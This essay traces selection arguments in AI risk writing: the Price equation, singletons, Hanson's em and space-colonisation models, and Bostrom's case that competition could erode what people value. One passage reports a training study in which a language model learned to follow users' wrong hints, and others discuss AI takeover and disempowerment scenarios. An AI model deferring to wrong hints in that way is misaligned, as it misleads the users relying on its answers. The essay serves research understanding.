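# How natural-selection arguments faded from AI risk thought and came back, 2000 to 2025

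## What a selection argument claims, and what a singleton is

A selection argument about artificial intelligence (AI) predicts the traits of future agents or institutions based on which variants spread, regardless of what anyone intends. Suppose several firms run their business through AI agents, and agents that skip safety checks finish their work sooner. Firms with such agents win customers, and their rivals copy them or shrink. After some years most agents skip the checks, which can happen even if everyone involved would have preferred otherwise.

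Around 2000, selection arguments were prominent among the few people who wrote about advanced AI. They then lost influence to the view that one self-improving AI would take control before competition could take effect, but they came back in the 2020s. The dispute uses terms from evolutionary biology and from earlier writing about the far future.

### What varies, what selects, and whether the winners are good

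The meaning of "selection will favour X" depends on what the variants are. They may be AI models, agents that people build from models, firms, states or ideas. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses what it calls a lineage, which can be all the running copies of one family of models, or one agent set-up followed from version to version. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the possible answers of a single language model, some of which become more probable during training. A conclusion about one kind of population doesn't necessarily apply to another. For example, competition could drive cautious firms out of business while every AI model on the market stays docile.

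A selection argument also needs something that does the selecting. Customers do it when they change suppliers, and armies do it when they win wars. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), the selectors are the people who allocate computing power. They choose which of an AI's successors to run, but not which successors it designs. For Soubki and colleagues, the selector is a training algorithm. When people choose which variants to copy based on traits they want, such as docility, the process is domestication. How closely AI development resembles domestication is one of the main points in dispute.

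Fitness, in this literature, means only the rate at which a variant multiplies, persists or expands relative to its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would be fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call its spread good. Selection can also favor good traits, as when customers pay for reliability. A pessimist and an enthusiast about machine competition can therefore agree on which variants will spread, but each needs a further premise about value to judge the outcome.

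### The Price equation

The core of the mathematics fits on one line. George Price published the equation in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, gives it in its simplest form:

**change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness**

The trait can be anything expressed as a number, such as height, caution, or a score of 1 for members that have some property and 0 for members that lack it. Relative fitness is a member's growth over one round divided by the population's average growth, so it always averages 1. Covariance measures how far two quantities go up and down together. Here it is the average, across all members, of each member's difference from the average trait multiplied by its difference from the average relative fitness. If members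 with more of the trait tend to outgrow the rest, the covariance is positive and the average trait rises by exactly that amount.

Selection depends on how well a variant does relative to others. Yudkowsky points out that a gene that saved its whole species from extinction would not become more common as a result, because carriers and non-carriers would benefit equally. Similarly, an AI agent whose caution averted a disaster that would have hit all agents equally would not increase its share, because the other agents would benefit just as much.

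Suppose a population has 1,000 agents, of which 100 are careless and 900 are careful. The number of careful agents stays constant, while the number of careless agents grows by 10% per round. After one round, 110 of the 1,010 agents are careless, or 10.9%. The equation gives the same answer. The population grows by a factor of 1.01, so relative fitness is 1.1/1.01, or 1.089, for the careless agents and 1/1.01, or 0.990, for the careful ones. With only two types, the covariance is the product of their shares times the difference in their relative fitness, which is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.099, or about 0.009. Adding this to the original careless share of 0.10 gives 0.109.

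The careless share rises by only nine tenths of a percentage point in the first round, and after five rounds it is still only 15%. It passes one half after about 23 rounds and reaches about 93% after fifty, when the careless agents have multiplied 117-fold. The 900 careful agents are all still there and still careful, but the population has grown to some 12,600. If the world had room for only a thousand agents, the shares would be the same and about 70 careful agents would be left.

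Fifty rounds take fifty years at one round a year, but only about four years at one a month. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models many AI generations passing within each human one. In that model, the alignment observed early on may differ considerably from what selection sustains in the end. Similarly, someone who checked the careless agents after five rounds would have badly underestimated how common they would become.

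The one-line version assumes that offspring have the same trait as their parents. Harris derives the fuller equation, which adds a second term for the average change between parent and offspring. In the example, that term could represent engineers repairing careless agents. Repairing about 8% of them each round would roughly cancel the effect of selection. In biology, the second term reflects small, random mutations. It could be far larger for AIs that design their successors, because a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris shows that, without further assumptions, average fitness in such a population need not rise.

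There is now some direct evidence that the equation applies to AI training. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right half the time or more, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less (with four options, a quarter is chance), hints had almost no effect on its answers by the end. Deference spread because deferential answers were often correct. The covariances, added up over training, matched the measured change in deference to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the hint always decides the answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*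 (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers another quantitative framework for why some traits become more common during such training.

This is good evidence about answers inside one model under one training algorithm, but not about firms or states. Soubki and colleagues also describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints rather than a forecast of where training will go. That limit applies to every selection argument, because the equation calculates the change in the average from a covariance but can't supply the covariance. Someone who predicts that careless AI will take over has to give reasons why carelessness will correlate with growth, and why that correlation will last for many rounds.

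### What stops the process

The example also shows how selection can fail. Suppose engineers write each new generation of agents from scratch, so the agents inherit nothing, and one in ten always comes out careless. Selection raises the careless share to 10.9% within a round, but the next round starts again at 10%, so the effect never accumulates.

Variation can also be missing. If every agent is careful, selection has nothing to favour. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about training, where a trait that no output shows can't become more or less common. Selection is also very slow when growth rates differ only slightly. If careless agents have an advantage of 0.1% per round instead of 10%, their share grows from 10% to only about 10.5% after fifty rounds.

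The process also needs repeated rounds. If a population fills all the available space and its members then neither die nor make way for newcomers, it stops evolving, even if its members differ and resources are scarce. In 2007, Yudkowsky used the point that scarcity and competition are not enough to argue that corporations and self-copying nanomachines would hardly evolve.

### One-step and cumulative selection

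Single-step selection sorts variants that already exist, and does so only once, though the sorting can take a while. The biologist Richard Dawkins, in a passage quoted on the website Spiral Nature, illustrated it with waves on a beach, which sort big pebbles from small ones "once and for all" and so produce some order without anyone planning it. The fifty rounds above are single-step selection because they only sort two types that were present from the start.

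Cumulative selection runs over many rounds, each starting from what the last one left, so it can build complex traits that no member had at the beginning. Kim Sterelny explains in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that biological adaptation depends on it because the parts of an organism fit each other so closely that almost any large random change is a disaster. A horse born with a horn, for example, would need a different skull and neck to carry the weight. Improvements therefore arrive in small steps, and the steps are slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can another gene that depends on it start spreading.

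An argument that competition will breed AI systems with elaborate new survival instincts requires cumulative selection, with faithful inheritance over many generations. The claim that reckless firms will displace careful ones requires only one step of selection, so objections about slow evolution and poor inheritance have much less force against it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated one-step selection with nanomachines that copy themselves until a built-in breaker shuts them off. A single mutant with a broken breaker would be enough to start runaway copying, without a long history of adaptation.

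### Singleton, takeoff, unipolar and multipolar

Selection requires rivals, and a singleton has none at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

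A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten. Bostrom also counts a universal moral code that is self-enforcing because its followers favor one another. A singleton may contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does today.

All the possible singletons would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. This matters for selection because, in a world of independent powers, one that restrains competition at home may lose out to others that don't, whereas a singleton has no outside competitor. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton could keep evolution under control. But a singleton could be bad, and unlike a bad state, it couldn't fall behind its neighbours or lose its people to them, because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom thought it more likely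 than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

A singleton could form through a fast AI takeoff. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. If a single project went through a fast takeoff before everyone else, its rivals might have no time to respond. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry lists an AI that has undergone an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement, among the things that could form a singleton. A future with one dominant power is unipolar, and a future with several competing powers is multipolar.

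Participants in this debate often link takeoff speed with polarity, but the two are separate variables. A slow takeoff could end in a unipolar world if the leading states merged their programmes by treaty. Several laboratories could go through a fast takeoff within the same few weeks, resulting in a multipolar world.

### The position in 2000 and the main works

In 2000, the expectation that machines would outcompete and replace people had well-known defenders. The roboticist Hans Moravec had set it out in *Mind Children* in the late 1980s and again in *Robot* in 1999, and he regarded the machines as humanity's rightful heirs. Others were alarmed. Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a 1998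 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A draft of Bostrom's paper on future evolution was circulating by May 2001.

The main works from 1994 to 2025 are these:

- 1994: Robin Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*, on the economics of copied human minds
- 1998: Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, on competition among space colonisers
- 1999: Hans Moravec, *Robot*, on machines as humanity's successors
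- 2000: Joy, *Why the future doesn't need us*, on the dangers of new technologies
- 2004: Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*, on competition and the loss of what people value
- 2005: Bostrom, *What is a Singleton?*, on the concept and its uses
- 2007: Yudkowsky, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, on the conditions for cumulative selection
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky, a debate across their shared blog on the speed of takeoff
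- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, on the paths to machine superintelligence and its dangers
- 2014: Scott Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch*, on competition that sacrifices what the competitors care about
- 2016: Hanson, *The Age of Em*, on a society of copied minds
- 2021: Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, on failures that no single agent causes
- 2023: Dan Hendrycks, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, on evolution among AI systems
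- 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, on institutions that stop needing people
- 2025: Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, on the limits of the comparison with natural selection

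## Hanson's models of copied minds and open frontiers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, kept making selection arguments through the years when most writers on AI had lost interest in them. He built two models, one of minds that can copy themselves and one of colonists spreading between the stars. Both models need only a few agents with unusual preferences, provided nobody can stop them, so they apply even if most people are not greedy or reckless.

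### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that engineers learn to imitate brain cells and synapses before anyone can write a human-level mind from scratch. They could then scan a particular person's brain and run it on a computer, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. The copy, which Hanson then called an upload and later an emulation, or em, behaves like the person scanned and can do that person's job.

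In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about having copies of herself around. The copy would have her training but none of her possessions, so she agrees if she expects it to find life worth living on what it can earn. The copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than such a copy needs, she has the same reason to agree to another copy.

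Most lawyers might refuse the offer, but this makes little difference as long as a few accept. Those few keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest level that any one of them will accept. Lawyers who wanted more lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large share of contract lawyers. Trades in which no em has experience follow later, because a copy can also borrow to pay for its training.

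Ordinary population growth doesn't have this effect on wages today, because children take decades to raise and economies can grow faster than families. Ems can work immediately, so their numbers can grow as fast as factories can build hardware.

As an invented example, suppose each em at first earns 100 times its running cost, and wages are inversely proportional to the square root of the population. When there are 100 times as many ems, each earns 10 times its running cost. After a 10,000-fold increase, wages equal running cost. That takes about 13 doublings, or little more than a year if the population doubles every month, which is roughly how fast Hanson later thought an em economy might grow. Total wages rise 100-fold, since 10,000 times as many workers each earn a hundredth as much. Wages per em can therefore fall while total wealth rises, and Hanson predicts both.

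In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that once 1,000 people have become ems that compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, the market will be competitive enough for almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the illustration, wages reach four times running cost after a 625-fold increase, or just over nine doublings.

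Living near subsistence would feel different for an em than for a poor human. Hanson expects most ems to live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or pain, because these comforts cost little once somebody has paid for the computer. But ems would lack free time, and he thinks they might work 12 hours a day.

### Which people get copied

Copying also changes the makeup of the population. On the same invented wage curve, suppose that the first ems are copies of three people in equal numbers. One person stops making copies when wages fall to 20 times running cost, another at 5 times, and the third when wages equal running cost. Until they stop, their copies multiply equally fast. By the time wages reach running cost, about 98% of all ems are copies of the least demanding person, 2% are copies of the next, and less than 0.1% are copies of the most demanding, though none of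 the three has changed their mind about anything.

Selection among ems (emulated minds) takes one step and has nearly perfect inheritance, since a new copy has exactly the values of the em it came from. Hanson argued in 1994 that the modern world had been changing too fast for Darwinian selection of human values to keep up, and that copying would let selection catch up.

Lenders would speed this up. They want borrowers who will repay, so Hanson expects them to seek out capable people with extreme or pliable values and finance their copies. This is a form of domestication, but it favors the same traits as competition for jobs.

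Hanson expects selection to favour whatever brings a line of copies the highest long-term financial return, including some leisure if rest makes the workers more productive. Ems who most enjoy having copies would multiply at first but then lose out, because they would spend too much on copies that don't earn back their cost. He also expects attitudes to death to change, because an em who doesn't mind making a copy that will probably go broke and stop running can take gambles that others refuse. Children would be a poor investment, because a trained adult is cheaper to copy than a child is to raise.

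In the 2016 book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Their members are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists or heads of state, and they tend to be religious, married, conscientious and devoted to work. Many split off a copy in the morning to do a task, and the copy ends by evening. Hanson thinks they would see this as forgetting a day's work rather than dying.

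### Objections to the em scenario

Hanson puts the odds of his forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch notes in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. But some objections concern the assumptions underlying the whole scenario.

Hanson's assumption that ems come first has held up worst. *The Age of Em* assumes AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. In a talk on the book, Hanson said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole path to human level would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

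The wage argument doesn't depend on ems, though. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies a simple growth model to intelligent machines of any kind. In the model, wages rise at first, because machines make people more productive at the jobs they still do, and can later fall as machines take over those jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour. If some essential input can't be scaled up quickly, adding AI workers lowers what each worker contributes. Wages could then fall towards the cost of running an AI, which is probably less than a human needs to survive. In both 1994 and 2016, Hanson therefore advised people to own assets and not to rely on wages.

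Hanson's predictions about values apply less well to AI. Ems start out with human values, and selection only affects whose values become common. An AI gets its values from whoever builds and trains it, so Hanson's model can't be used to predict which values selection would start from. A reviewer for Econlib (2016) thought the difference between ems and AIs would be modest in practice, because people would choose the most robot-like humans to emulate, and that it was silly to discuss the love lives of ems. Hanson argues in the book that brains are too complex to alter much. He expects some ems to have less interest in art, sex or parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

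Governments might also ban or limit copying. Hanson replied in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would develop ems anyway, and that even a world government might miss secret copying. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that if economies can double in weeks, a country that allows the most productive kinds of em could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Others would have to follow or submit. Hanson also argues in the opening chapters of *The Age of Em* that loose limits on reproduction can select for those best at getting around them.

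These are good reasons to doubt that a patchwork of national bans would last, but they are weaker against a worldwide system of control, which ems might make easier to build. Shulman describes police who are all copies of one trusted em, replaced with new copies of the original before their loyalties can drift. He also describes joint teams, with copies from each party's own line of ems, that would check that everyone keeps to a treaty. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans. If politicians feel forced to act, he would rather they tax ems and compensate the people who lose out than ban copying.

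A cartel could also hold wages up. In a 1994 footnote, Hanson specified that there must be enough willing ems that they can't effectively conspire. He also accepted that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to recover the cost of training. On the invented wage curve, a single clan that controlled all copying would earn the largest surplus by stopping at a 2,500-fold increase, with wages at twice running cost. With ten equal clans, each choosing its own numbers and taking the others' as given, wages would be about 5% above running cost. If wages fell more steeply as the population grew, a single clan could keep them much higher.

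How well ems live depends heavily on how close their wages are to subsistence. In a review of the book, the blog Bayesian Investor (2016) asked whether Hanson meant 1% above subsistence or 50%, and thought he hinted at 50%. Hanson's "factor of four" would allow even more. An em that earns 50% more than it costs to run can afford a fair amount of life outside work, so the slogan that ems live at subsistence overstates what the model shows.

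### The race for the frontier

Selection for speed drives the second model. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines a wave of colonists moving outward from one star system. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony there. The colony eventually launches new seeds towards oases further out, but many of these seeds fail on the way.

Hanson assumes that colonists have or develop different preferences, and that each colony decides for itself. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the wave of colonization has been travelling for a very long time.

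In another invented example, all colonists fly 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Most are patient and stay 80 years at each oasis before launching seeds, but a small, hasty minority stays only 60. The patient colonists therefore advance 10 light-years every 100 years, and the hasty ones 10 light-years every 80 years. At a distance of 1,000 light-years, the hasty colonists arrive after 8,000 years. The patient ones arrive after 10,000 and find many of the best oases taken. Even if patient colonists outnumbered hasty ones a thousand to one at the start, the colonists at the leading edge would end up being hasty.

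The hasty colonists must also leave enough descendants to keep going. In Hanson's model, the number of successors that a colony can expect at the very front, where every oasis ahead is still free, is

**successors per colony = seeds launched ÷ seeds needed for one to survive the trip**

If this number is above 1 for the colonists in front, some of them could launch a little earlier or fly a little further and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until the leading edge is stable. The number there is exactly 1, and colonists travel at the highest average speed they can sustain without dying out, so any who spend resources on something else fall behind.

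Several of Hanson's predictions follow from this. However many seeds a colony at the front launches, on average only one founds a new colony. If the risk per light-year is constant, colonists leave only once local growth has begun to slow, because until then they gain by staying longer. At the leading edge, a million tough seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Further back, where other colonists have already taken many oases, seeds land at poorer sites, stay longer and fall further behind.

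Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and move on. He asks whether such a wave could already have passed Earth, since astronomers see huge amounts of apparently unused matter and starlight. This is possible in the model, but the model also predicts a visible wall of activity at some distance and a local shortage of resources for fast growth.

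Some astronomers had used selection to reach the opposite conclusion. Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their own star systems, so the galaxy would fill with stable and ethical ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly expected aggressive civilisations to destroy themselves before they could spread. In these arguments, selection favours civilisations that survive in their home systems, whereas in Hanson's it favours the colonists who expand fastest at the frontier. If most civilisations destroy themselves early, both could apply in turn, with colonists from the surviving civilisations then selected for speed.

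### Selection behind the frontier

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson restates the model as a forecast for the next million years and spells out more of its assumptions. The model requires enough variety among colonists, enough generations, and enough stability of character from one generation to the next. It also requires that invading a settled oasis take more resources than it yields. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that all these assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants at that date.

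He also describes when people could still prevent the race. While the region near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and technology levels off, those forces can no longer catch colonists with a long head start. If enough colonists of different kinds have escaped by then, central control over the frontier is permanently lost.

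The 2008 version also changes the account of the region behind the front, which Hanson had described in 1998 as mostly quiet, with few colonists left. He now points out that selection works only weakly against colonists who occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources, at oases far behind the edge, to descendants who settle down. Because defence takes few resources, these settlers could hold their oases and gradually fill the empty ones nearby, and they might live in almost any way.

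Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, where, by Hanson's own analysis, the settlers' way of life is "somewhat arbitrary". This weakens the model as a forecast of what most of the future will be like. Competition at the frontier determines whose descendants arrive first, but not necessarily how they live afterwards. Shulman later objected that even colonists at the front would have to give up very little to keep something of value.

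### Hanson's view of these futures

Hanson wrote in 2008 that he was neither praising the frontier world nor warning against it, and that his reaction would depend on the realistic alternatives. He is more positive about ems. In 1994 he argued that an em who chooses many poor copies over one rich self is like a parent who prefers the expense of children to a life of leisure. He thought ordinary humans could grow rich from their investments, and he wanted to speed up the technology so that the change would be less sudden and less unequal. His 2016 book concludes that the em world does well by utilitarian standards because it contains a vast number of people who find their lives worth living.

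That judgement relies on what the ems think of their own lives, and the model selects for people who value life even when it is hard. Their approval may be sincere, but they would approve whether or not an outsider had good reason to agree. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson told readers who study the details and still want to disown such descendants that "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

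Hanson thinks the present is an exception, and *The Age of Em* calls the industrial era a "dreamtime" in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that leaves few descendants. The clearest sign of this is the low birth rate of rich countries. Hanson expects selection to return eventually and living standards to fall back to near subsistence, unless there is very strong global control of reproduction. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he called competition one of the most robust guides to what strange future worlds will be like.

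Lately Hanson has worried more about too little selection than too much. There used to be many human cultures, and those that worked badly died out or copied their neighbours. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his argument that cultures now vary far less and face less selection, while activism and elite status contests change them rapidly. Hanson predicts that population will fall and innovation will stop in around 50 to 100 years. The notes to his interview on The Trajectory, a podcast about what might succeed humanity, describe a world order that is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive one. "Drift" is a debatable name for this, since in biology it means change without selection, and ideas that lower birth rates may be spreading because selection favours ideas that spread well, regardless of their effect on the people who hold them. Hanson has become a little more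 hopeful that the problem can be solved if human-level AI or ems arrive before the decline.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson counts AIs as descendants in the literal Darwinian sense. He defines a descendant as a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one helped cause it, and that tends to produce more things like itself. AIs qualify because they are inheriting human culture, even though they have no DNA. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people should treat AIs as descendants.

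When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Hanson responded the same day in the post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He summarised one of their core arguments as the claim that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances.

Several readers of the post on descendants objected that a definition can't determine what people should care about. People love particular children and feel attached to humanity because of what humans share, and neither feeling automatically extends to whatever inherits their culture. Hanson's theory of selection may explain why parents indulge their children, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to indulge a machine that replaces them.

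## Bostrom's 2004 argument that competition could remove what people value

Bostrom built on both of Hanson's models in *The Future of Human Evolution* and took a much darker view of where they lead. Hanson was among those who commented on the essay, which had circulated in draft since 2001. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some future agents will spend part of their resources on things they value for their own sake, such as play, love or art. Others will spend everything on growth.
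2. Spending on play, love or art may slow an agent's growth.
3. If it does, and nobody interferes for long enough, the agents that only grow will end up with almost everything.
4. This would be a disaster, even if the other agents survived.
5. Only a singleton could reliably prevent it.

Bostrom calls agents that spend resources on play, love or art "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He offers the argument as a possibility, not a forecast. He thinks nobody has a strong reason to believe that such spending will be a handicap, or that it won't.

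### The record of progress

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, people can expect things to keep improving because evolution has a good record. It started with simple replicators and produced consciousness, language and reason, and culture and technology have since added longer lives and greater wealth.

His first objection is that the record may owe a lot to luck. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it starts, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Anyone who does wonder must live on one of the planets where life survived, and will look back on a long run of success. People on Earth would see this kind of history whether the odds had been good or terrible, so they can't infer the odds from it.

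He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that intelligent life was almost bound to arise. Even so, he argues, the trend could turn bad without a war or an asteroid strike, and while life kept getting more complex and intelligent. He describes two ways this might happen.

### Mindless outsourcers, and all work and no fun

In the first scenario, some people become ems and copy themselves. Researchers later learn to isolate parts of an em's mind, such as its arithmetic or its command of language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so standards spread. An em can then drop its own arithmetic and buy time on a better module when it does its accounts. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to run its personal life. Some ems prefer to do these things themselves, like people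 who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient ems outcompete them over time.

The economy might eventually consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, and minds as complex as a human's but built quite differently. Bostrom thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. But he worries that nobody in this economy would be conscious. Most people don't think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, and a colony of modules might be like a company with no staff, which could be enormously rich without anyone there to benefit.

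This scenario requires that minds can be divided into modules that are useful separately. That may not be possible. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and a whole human-like mind might be the most efficient package. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it, because human minds evolved under limits that software doesn't have. A brain can't copy one of its parts at will or send huge amounts of data straight to another brain.

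In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. The fittest might be those who do nothing but dull, intense work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

### Why art and play may not last

Like Hanson, Bostrom thinks the present is a misleading guide to whether evolution will keep producing people who like art and play, because human motives are far out of equilibrium with the modern world. For example, a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do this. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, genes and cultures that favour large families would spread. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

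As in Hanson's model, free copying of ems would drive income down to around subsistence. Bostrom adds that colonising space at the speed of light wouldn't prevent this, because resources would grow only as a power of time, while the population could grow exponentially. The leisure people have now is therefore weak evidence that leisure will survive selection later.

But this can't be the full explanation, since people in the Pleistocene also did many things with no obvious use. A common explanation is that such behavior is a display that is hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens have evolved to find such tails attractive. Dancing, wit and generosity may likewise be evidence of health, intelligence or wealth that others can't observe directly. If future agents also need to prove their qualities, art might survive as a way to do so.

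Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas ems would reproduce by copying. Second, future agents may be able to prove their qualities with fewer resources. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make a lot of display pointless. Third, display can take worthless forms. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed for status by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

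This is reason to doubt that art will survive as display, but it doesn't show that art will disappear. Curiosity might improve research and friendship might improve teamwork, so competition could preserve both. Bostrom makes a strong case against confident optimism, but his argument gives little support for being confident that competition will remove what people value.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

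In nature, an outcompeted organism usually loses its resources to its rival and dies out. Bostrom points out that eudaimonic agents could instead survive indefinitely, perhaps without their numbers falling, while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. He doubts they could hold off much richer rivals forever. Even if they could, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

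How bad this is depends on what people want from the future. A millionth of the Milky Way would still contain at least 100,000 stars, which is plenty for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in comfort. Bostrom's judgement requires the further view that failing to create a vast number of good lives is a terrible loss.

### From blocked variants to a singleton

Bostrom sees only two ways to change the outcome. Society could prevent agents that seek only growth from arising, or change the fitness function, which is how an agent's growth depends on its traits.

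Preventing copying errors would be fairly easy, because an uploaded mind can check that a copy is identical before running it. But new kinds of character could also come from combining modules, enhancing abilities, learning, or meeting new ideas. Stopping all of these might require a frozen society with no experiments, which Bostrom thinks would be bad in itself. It would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves, outsource their minds and give up leisure if it helped them get ahead, and even a few such people would be enough for selection to act on.

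The remaining option is to change the fitness function, which laws and institutions already affect. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be costly if outsourcing is the best way to do many jobs. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that avoid it. The government needn't suppress every agent that lacks an interest in play, since robots without feelings could produce wealth for eudaimonic agents to enjoy.

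Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect what people value without a subsidy, even though they could spend their own money on it. Powerful growth-seekers might steal from the others or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and nobody yet owns most of the universe. The values of eudaimonic agents might also change over the ages, and any who lost interest in play would need replacing. People might also free-ride. If a million people all wanted eudaimonic agents to exist in the far future, each might leave it to the others, because no one person's contribution would make a noticeable difference.

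A single country that intervened would fall behind its neighbours. In an invented example, a country has two groups with equal wealth. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends 1% of its gains on play and grows by 9.9%. If the government taxes the first group's gains at 0.5% and gives the proceeds to the second, both grow by 9.95%. An equally wealthy neighbour with no playful citizens grows by 10%. After 1,000 years, the country with the tax has about 39% of the two countries' combined wealth, down from half.

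Selection thus reappears at the level of states. A government that foresees losing to other states might drop its policy long before that happens, so the damage could come early. Bostrom therefore concludes that if competition tends to eliminate eudaimonic agents, only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could control that competition in the long run.

Bostrom does describe one way that eudaimonic agents might survive without anyone planning a singleton. In a general war over resources, coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaimonic agents might end up on the winning side. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, the winners would never turn on these members. But the victorious alliance would itself be a singleton, so he regards war as a wasteful, risky and indirect way to reach one. He also warns that a singleton could become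 a permanent, global tyranny, and leaves open what policies make sense today.

### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Ten years later, Bostrom reused much of this material in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, on multipolar outcomes. The reading guide *Superintelligence 17* notes that predicting such an outcome requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what they want. With a singleton, almost everything depends on what the singleton wants.

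The chapter begins by comparing people with horses in economic terms. Carriages and ploughs once made horses more productive, but cars and tractors then replaced them, and the US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people own capital and can vote. If they kept their property, they could become very rich without wages, but in the long run the clans that saved most would own nearly everything.

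In 2004, Bostrom mostly described agents who spread because of what they wanted. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, investors do much of the selecting. They copy ems (brain emulations) who are willing to work for subsistence, perhaps even ems who would give any surplus back, and they adjust workers' moods for productivity. This is domestication, with investors breeding workers for profit. Bostrom says we don't know what mood would be most productive. Life in the em economy could be close to paradise if that mood is joyful eagerness, but worse than no life at all if it is anxious concentration.

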